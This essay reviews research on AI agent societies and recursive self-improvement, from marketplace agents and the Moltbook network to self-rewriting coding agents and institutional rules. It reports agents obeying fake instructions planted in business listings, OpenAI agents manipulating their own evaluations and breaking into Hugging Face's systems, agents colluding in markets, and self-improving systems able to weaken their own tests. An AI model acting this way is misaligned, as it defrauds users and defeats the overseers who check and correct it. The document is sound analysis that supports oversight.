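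The best agents came close to the best possible result when they started with the three most suitable businesses. They did less well with an ordinary search, though most still did better than they would have by buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. When the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to reason very little, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could choose from.

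The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases. Bansal and colleagues describe this as an advantage of 10 to 30 times over later offers, so a restaurant in this market would gain more from replying faster than from serving better food.

The random traders in Gode and Sunder's auction did well because the auction matched the best bids with the best offers, whereas the agents in Magentic Marketplace have to compare offers themselves. Collecting offers for a few minutes before showing any of them might remove much of the advantage of speed, but it would not protect the weaker models from manipulation. Some of them sent all their payments to businesses whose descriptions contained fake instructions. The strongest models mostly resisted such tricks, and newer models may also be better at comparing offers.

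### A society that nobody organised

In all these experiments, researchers decided how the agents would interact. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, agents could post, comment and vote as they liked. When the site had more than two million registered agents, Li and colleagues posted questions there without revealing that the questions were a test.

The study began with 2,158 very hard exam questions. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. Both models are commonly used to run agents on Moltbook. On the site, at least one comment gave the right answer for 0.19% of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14%. These rates were low mainly because 98.4% of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that were discussed, the discussions got 3 right, compared with 5 for GPT-5.2 and 7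 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With so few questions, that difference could easily be chance, but the society clearly failed the strict test over the whole set.

Easier tasks showed that the agents' ability was not the main problem. Li and colleagues posted 103 school mathematics problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments, so that a reader had to combine them. Nobody else commented on 93 of the problems. On the other ten, 12 comments attempted a solution and 11 were right. The researchers also posted 50 threads in which agents only had to continue counting. Thirty-five threads received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the rest gave the right next number.

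The test measures whether agents help strangers without being told to, and people on a social network might ignore hard exam questions too. It therefore reveals little about what two million agents could do with a common task and a reason to work on it, but it is good evidence that putting many capable agents in one place does not make them solve problems together.

It is also unclear how many of the agents were autonomous. The security company Wiz reported in February 2026 that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, and that nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement, because agents that run on a schedule post at regular intervals unless someone intervenes. Li found that none of the six best-known episodes on the site, which included agents apparently founding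 a religion, came from a clearly autonomous agent.

*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) presents case studies of three Moltbook agents and argues that machine signatures in their activity rule out a human puppeteer. If that is right, at least some agents acted on their own, but three cases can't show how common this was. Owners can also influence an agent without writing its posts by editing the files that hold its character and memory, so an agent might follow its own schedule and still pursue its owner's idea.

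These doubts matter less because the agents on Moltbook failed to solve the exam questions. A success would have been hard to interpret, since people might have supplied the answers. But the number of registered agents may still greatly exaggerate how many were active.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had formed conventions and a division of labour in July without anyone planning it. Some of this coordination was for harmful ends. Like the agents on Moltbook, they could read each other's messages, but they also had a reason to, because they were working on similar tasks.

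## Whether an AI that builds a society has improved itself

OpenAI's agents organised themselves without a plan, which is roughly how Evans and colleagues expect AI to advance.

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, and not from better individual brains.
2. AI continues this series, because language models learn from what human societies have written.
3. So the next leap will come from societies of agents and people, and from the institutions that organise them.

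The first premise holds well for the last 20,000 years, when human abilities grew enormously but human brains did not. It is much weaker for earlier times. Our brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, so better hardware was part of at least one leap. Evans and colleagues write that intelligence in primates grew with the size of their social groups, not with the difficulty of their habitats. But the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whom they cite for this, found that species in larger groups have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. On his account, society and hardware improved together. Alex DeCasien and colleagues dispute the link between group size and brain size in *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality* (2017), which compared more than 140 species.

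The second premise correctly describes where language models get their abilities, but it doesn't establish how they will get better ones. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became better than people at Go with no society to learn from.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. People formed societies partly because they had no other way to become more capable. They couldn't enlarge their own brains, but AI developers can make a model larger, train it for longer or let it compute for longer on each problem. Human history is therefore poor evidence about whether forming societies will work better for AI than these other methods.

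A society can also solve problems without improving itself. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that starts a society inside itself to solve a hard problem. If a member of that society meets a hard part of the problem, it starts a society of its own. Each society dissolves once it has solved its problem. The process is recursive, like a committee with subcommittees, but the agent is no better than before unless some of what the societies learned goes into its weights, notes or rules.

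### Drawing out what was already there

In most AI societies so far, the language model never changes, so a sceptic can object that the society only draws out ability the model already had.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They studied methods that improve an agent by repeatedly rewriting its instructions, notes or supporting code while the model stays fixed. For each of 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain of more than 3 points, they looked for the one rule in the new instructions that seemed to matter most, and gave the original agent only that rule. This one-sentence rule typically recovered 90% of the gain. Often it told the agent to write its answers in the only format the grader accepted, which raises the agent's score but hardly makes it more capable.

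The objection also applies to training that does change the model. Yang Yue and colleagues asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) whether such training adds new abilities. The trained models were right more often on a single try. But when every model could try many times, the models without this training solved at least as many problems. So anyone who says drawing out an ability isn't improvement may have to say the same about much of the training behind today's reasoning models.

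It is also unclear what it means for a model to "have" an ability. If a model finds the right answer once in a thousand tries and can't tell which answer is right, nobody can use that ability without checking about a thousand answers. A society that reliably finds the right one has added something to what the model could do. In the experiments with scattered clues, no agent could have worked out the answer alone, no matter how long someone questioned it.

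The main reply is that the self is the whole organisation rather than any of its members. If so, changing the organisation's rules changes the self. When the company in the earlier example replaced its single reviewer with a committee of three, it made more money from the same projects with equally able reviewers. It would be odd to say that the company had not improved just because none of its reviewers had.

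This reply seems right, but the objection still holds as a claim about how far such a society can improve. Qi and colleagues say a key limitation of Economy of Minds is that only the agents' instructions adapt, which may hold the society back on tasks that require new skills. Human history suggests that such limits can be very far away, since people with much the same brains went from stone tools to sequencing genomes. But people keep learning throughout their lives, whereas a fixed model has only its notes and may not use them well. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) reports that agents reliably use raw records of their past attempts but frequently overlook or misread condensed summaries of them. This is a problem for a cultural ratchet, which depends on condensed knowledge because nobody has time to read the full record of what came before.

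### Agents that rewrite their own code

A programming agent can edit its own code as well as its notes. That code determines which tools the model can use, what it sees and the order in which it works.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one programming agent that had two simple tools, for running commands and editing files. The agent studied records of its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into a copy of its code. If the copy could still edit code, it joined an archive. The system picked the next parent from this archive, favouring agents that scored well and had few offspring. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

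After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools. They had also started making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best one. Several attempts take more computation than one, so an equal-compute comparison might show a smaller gain.

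The gains did carry over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used while evolving, the first agent's code solved 19.0% of the software problems and the evolved code solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, a model from OpenAI, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. The improvement was about four times as large in percentage points with Claude as with o3-mini, so how much an agent gains from better organisation depends on the model inside it.

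In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent learns only from its own line of descent. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) let agents learn from each other. Each group had only two agents, and each read the other's code changes, failed attempts and test results before rewriting itself. These agents reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while agents that evolved separately reached 56.7%. On Polyglot the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%.

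This is some of the best evidence that a society can help AI to improve. Both methods created the same number of agents and cost about $13,000 for a run on SWE-bench, so the comparison is at nearly equal compute. A plausible explanation is that sharing spread useful tools between branches. The best agent from the sharing method combined eight of the nine most useful tools the agents had invented. The best agent from the other method had only five, and the other four stayed in the separate branches where they had appeared.

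Not all of the sharing agents' rise from 20.0% to 71.0% came from evolution, because the researchers replaced the model with a stronger one for the last third of the run. They did the same for the agents that evolved separately, so the comparison between the methods is still fair. The sharing method also did much worse than Economy of Minds when Qi and colleagues tested it on their open-ended scientific questions.

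Neither coding system shows clearly whether the agents became better at improving themselves or only at programming. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people designed the procedure for choosing what an agent works on next, and the agents couldn't change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. They let agents evolve on two tasks: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and designing rewards that train a simulated robot to move. They then applied the evolved improvement procedures to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

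In 50 rounds on the new task, the original procedure typically achieved nothing, while the evolved procedures made substantial progress. Nearly all of the benefit came from the procedures rather than the task-solving code that came with them. An earlier gain therefore made a later one easier, on a task that neither the original nor the evolved procedures had been designed for. However, the first agent scored zero on the mathematics task because it gave its grades in the wrong format, so part of the evolved procedures' advantage may have come from finding and fixing that error. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The model and the tests stayed fixed throughout, and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments.

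### Where to draw the boundary

Whether these systems improved themselves depends on what counts as the system. Suppose one of Weng's agents writes itself a better editing tool, and the researchers later replace its model with a stronger one.

If the self is the model's weights, as the sceptic's objection assumes, there was no self-improvement. The editing tool left the weights unchanged, and the replacement swapped one self for another.

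If the self is the model together with its tools and code, the new editing tool is clearly a self-improvement. The new model is less clearly one, because somebody else arranged the replacement.

If the self is the population, improvement depends on whether good ideas spread. A population can improve through members that are worse than their parents. Twice in its run on SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that scored lower than its parent but whose descendants outscored every earlier agent. But people, not the population, wrote the rule for selecting parents.

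If the self is a company that runs the agents and trains both models, then even replacing one model with the other is self-improvement. But this self includes hundreds or thousands of people, who may have done most of the work.

A wider boundary around the self makes self-improvement easier to find but less informative about AI. For their claim to be interesting, Evans and colleagues need a boundary between the extremes, around a population of agents, perhaps with some people in it, in which the agents do a good share of the improving. The choice of boundary is partly empirical, because a self with fixed weights should run into limits that a self able to retrain its model would not. Running the same system for much longer would show whether its gains level off. Zhang and colleagues leave this open for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

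### Judging one's own changes

A system that changes itself has to tell good changes from bad ones, which is surprisingly difficult. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of its tasks, and a change would raise this to 53%. If the old and new versions each try ten tasks, and a coin toss settles ties, the new version wins only about 55% of the time. With a hundred tasks each, it wins about 66% of the time. A system that accepts whichever version scored higher will therefore make many mistakes and build later changes on them.

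Zeng and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to self-improving agents is identifying which proposed changes are better, rather than a lack of good ideas. They ran seven methods a total of 1,030 times. In one experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, they collected 100 proposed sets of instructions. A typical set led to success 49.2% of the time, and the best set for each task did so 61.8% of the time. Most of this difference was luck, but luck doesn't account for about 3 points of it, so some proposals were better than others. The usual ways of choosing between two proposals, by test scores or by a language model's judgment, picked the better one only 45 to 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

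Even a system that chooses changes at random can appear to improve. If it tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score, its recorded score will rise through luck. Luck can also distort comparisons between methods. In the papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, a new method typically beat its strongest rival by 3.4 points. Reliably detecting a true difference that small on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 runs of each method, but almost all of the surveyed results came from a single run. The 14-point lead that Weng and colleagues report is less likely to be luck, since repeated runs of the methods that Zeng and colleagues tested typically varied by only 2 to 4 points.

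A flaw in the test is worse than random mistakes, which point in different directions, because it rewards the same mistake in every round and so entrenches it. Zeng and colleagues repaired several tests with such flaws, for example by having the grader accept right answers in any format. When they scored the same agents again, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of old versions, so it can return to one that scored badly by accident. This offers some protection against random mistakes, much as slow learners did in March's simulation. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how productive their whole branch of descendants is. Neither approach helps against a flawed test, because both still rely on its scores.

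One could also let the system improve its tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Hyperagents* that a fully self-referential system should, in principle, be able to change how it evaluates itself. But it could then raise its score by making the test easier. Other agents could act as examiners, but they will miss the same flaws if they are copies of the same model. Evans and colleagues would probably want an outside examiner, since they write that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself.

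### Companies whose agents do research

At an AI company, people and agents already work together on the next model, and the company's products get better every year. Much of this improvement comes from growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computation available for AI grows about tenfold a year. Chip performance for the same price rises by a factor of about 1.5, spending on chips rises by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Without the better algorithms, the yearly increase would be less than fourfold. If systems were compared using equal amounts of computation, only the gains from algorithms would remain. Algorithms are also the part the companies do most to produce themselves, since the chips mostly come from suppliers and much of the money comes from investors.

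The share of this research that AI does is harder to determine. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. By its own count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Yet Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These two findings are consistent. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the staff did the other 74% as fast as before, the work would take 74% as long, and the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to take over at least half of the work. The real effect is probably smaller than 1.35, because supervising Claude takes time. It could be larger if Claude also does useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

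Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so the index has a version of the evaluation problem. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the 26% figure may be too high. That bias is less likely to explain the rise since February, unless the rating models also changed how they judge.

Even a much higher share wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because the feedback could still be weak or run into the bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Genewein and colleagues think that AI has only just begun to automate AI research and that nobody knows when such obstacles will start to slow it down. They recommend that researchers keep measuring how far the automation has gone, which takes few resources and could improve forecasts considerably.

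The index also doesn't distinguish a society of agents from a single capable agent. A project that a researcher hands to one agent working alone counts as much as a project led by fifty agents with specialised roles. So the figures are evidence that AI contributes to its own improvement, but not that it does so by forming societies.

### The four conditions applied

The table applies the four conditions for self-improvement to the main cases.

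| | Gain at equal compute | The system made the change | The gain lasts and carries over | The gain makes the next one easier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society of thought in one model | Not shown, since longer traces may explain part of it | Partly: the habit arose in training that people designed | Lasts in the weights, with little evidence about other tasks | Perhaps: models that had seen dialogues learned faster afterwards |
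| Economy of Minds | Not shown, since the society makes many extra calls to the model | Partly: agents rewrote instructions under rules that people wrote | Partly: practice on easier problems helped with harder ones | Not tested |
| Self-rewriting agents | Likely for sharing over separate evolution, unclear for the total gain | Yes for the code, but people chose the model and the tests | Yes across models, less clearly across kinds of task | Yes in one experiment, over 50 rounds |
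| AI company whose agents do research | Yes, through better algorithms | Yes if the staff count as part of the system, and less clearly for the AI alone | Yes | Plausible, but of unknown strength |

Economy of Minds is rated "partly" on whether its improvement carries over, because the system worked on easy mathematics problems first and its success rate on the hardest level still rose from around 10% to about 20%. But all of these problems came from the same collection.

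The company does best, but largely because it has the widest boundary. Among the systems made only of AI, the self-rewriting agents come closest, but they worked in groups of two or with an archive, which is hardly a society in Evans and colleagues' sense. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a large share of the gains in this area comes from better engineering and not from anything recursive. It cites a comparison of 34 ways to spend extra computation, including debate between agents. The best scored 7.1 points higher than ordinary step-by-step reasoning but used about twenty times as much computation. The survey also mentions a more useful kind of test, which gives the same amount of computation to agents that improve alone and to agents that can watch their peers.

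### Who writes the rules

The agents in Economy of Minds rewrite their instructions, but people wrote the rules for the auction, the rent and the rewards. John reports that Chloe Huangyuan Su, the study's second author, wants to move on to "institutions of minds". Agents in such a system might assess how well they work together, identify which rules help or hinder them, and propose better ones. This would be much closer to a society that improves itself.

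Building a society would also make improvements harder to evaluate. One can test a new instruction on a single task, but a rule about rent shows its effects only over a society's whole life. When Qi and colleagues made the rent ten times higher, the average score in mathematics fell from 43.9% to 41.8%. Zeng and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a difference of 3.4 points takes between 5 and 23 runs of each version, depending on the benchmark. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting the 2.1-point difference in rent's effect would take about 2.6 times as many. If societies vary as much as the agents Zeng and colleagues studied, reliably telling which of the two rents is better would take between 13 and 60 societies under each.

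An AI that builds a society could at least run experiments on it. A government can't try a new law on one copy of a country and keep another copy for comparison, but researchers can put identical populations of agents under different rules. Törnberg proposes a research programme of this kind, based on a principle he calls institutional learning. Designers can't get an institution right once and for all because its members adapt to the rules, so someone has to watch what happens and revise the rules. For example, a journal for AI agents that do research might require them to review other papers before submitting their own. If the agents responded with superficial reviews, the journal would have to start reviewing the reviews.

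Törnberg proposes six other principles, which he thinks researchers should also test rather than assume. Members should contribute to the common resources they use. Authority should be open to challenge. An institution should separate tasks that call for different judgments, such as deciding whether a finding is sound and whether it is important. It should collect independent opinions, with reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. It should reward members who find mistakes. People should set the aims, while agents choose how to pursue them.

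These principles come from research on human institutions and may not work for AI. A scientist usually wants to protect her reputation, but an agent that has lost its reputation can return as a fresh copy. Törnberg proposes holding the people or organisations that operate the agents responsible. He runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that follows five of the principles, but he presents it as an illustration, not yet as evidence.

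Törnberg's argument for human authority starts from the difference between what a collective can do and whether it does what people want. OpenAI's agents probably achieved things together in July that none of them could have done alone. They also organised to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the evaluation system. Someone who looked only at capability might count all of this as improvement. Experiments can show whether a population keeps to the aims it was given, but Törnberg points out that they can't show whether those aims are legitimate. People have to decide that, and he adds that whoever decides must answer to everyone affected.

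*A Society of Researchers* (2026) would give agents more freedom. No person or agent would tell a lead researcher what to work on, and institutions would decide only which proposals get resources. Agents would have a broad purpose instead of a specific goal, because a capable system tends to achieve a specific goal at the expense of whatever the goal leaves out. The disagreement with Törnberg is smaller than it sounds, since whoever controls the computing time still greatly influences what gets studied. The paper also cites evidence that written instructions are not enough. In simulated markets, enforced rules cut the share of runs with severe collusion among agents from 50% to 5.6%, while telling the agents not to collude had no reliable effect.

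The enforced rules would give little protection if agents could repeal them. Törnberg draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who distinguished everyday rules, the rules for making them, and constitutional rules about who holds authority. In an institution of minds built on this distinction, the agents could change the rent or the auction, while people kept control of the rewards, the tests and who may change what. The agents would still be improving their own society, since self-improvement requires only that they contribute to the change. They couldn't do it by rewriting the tests.
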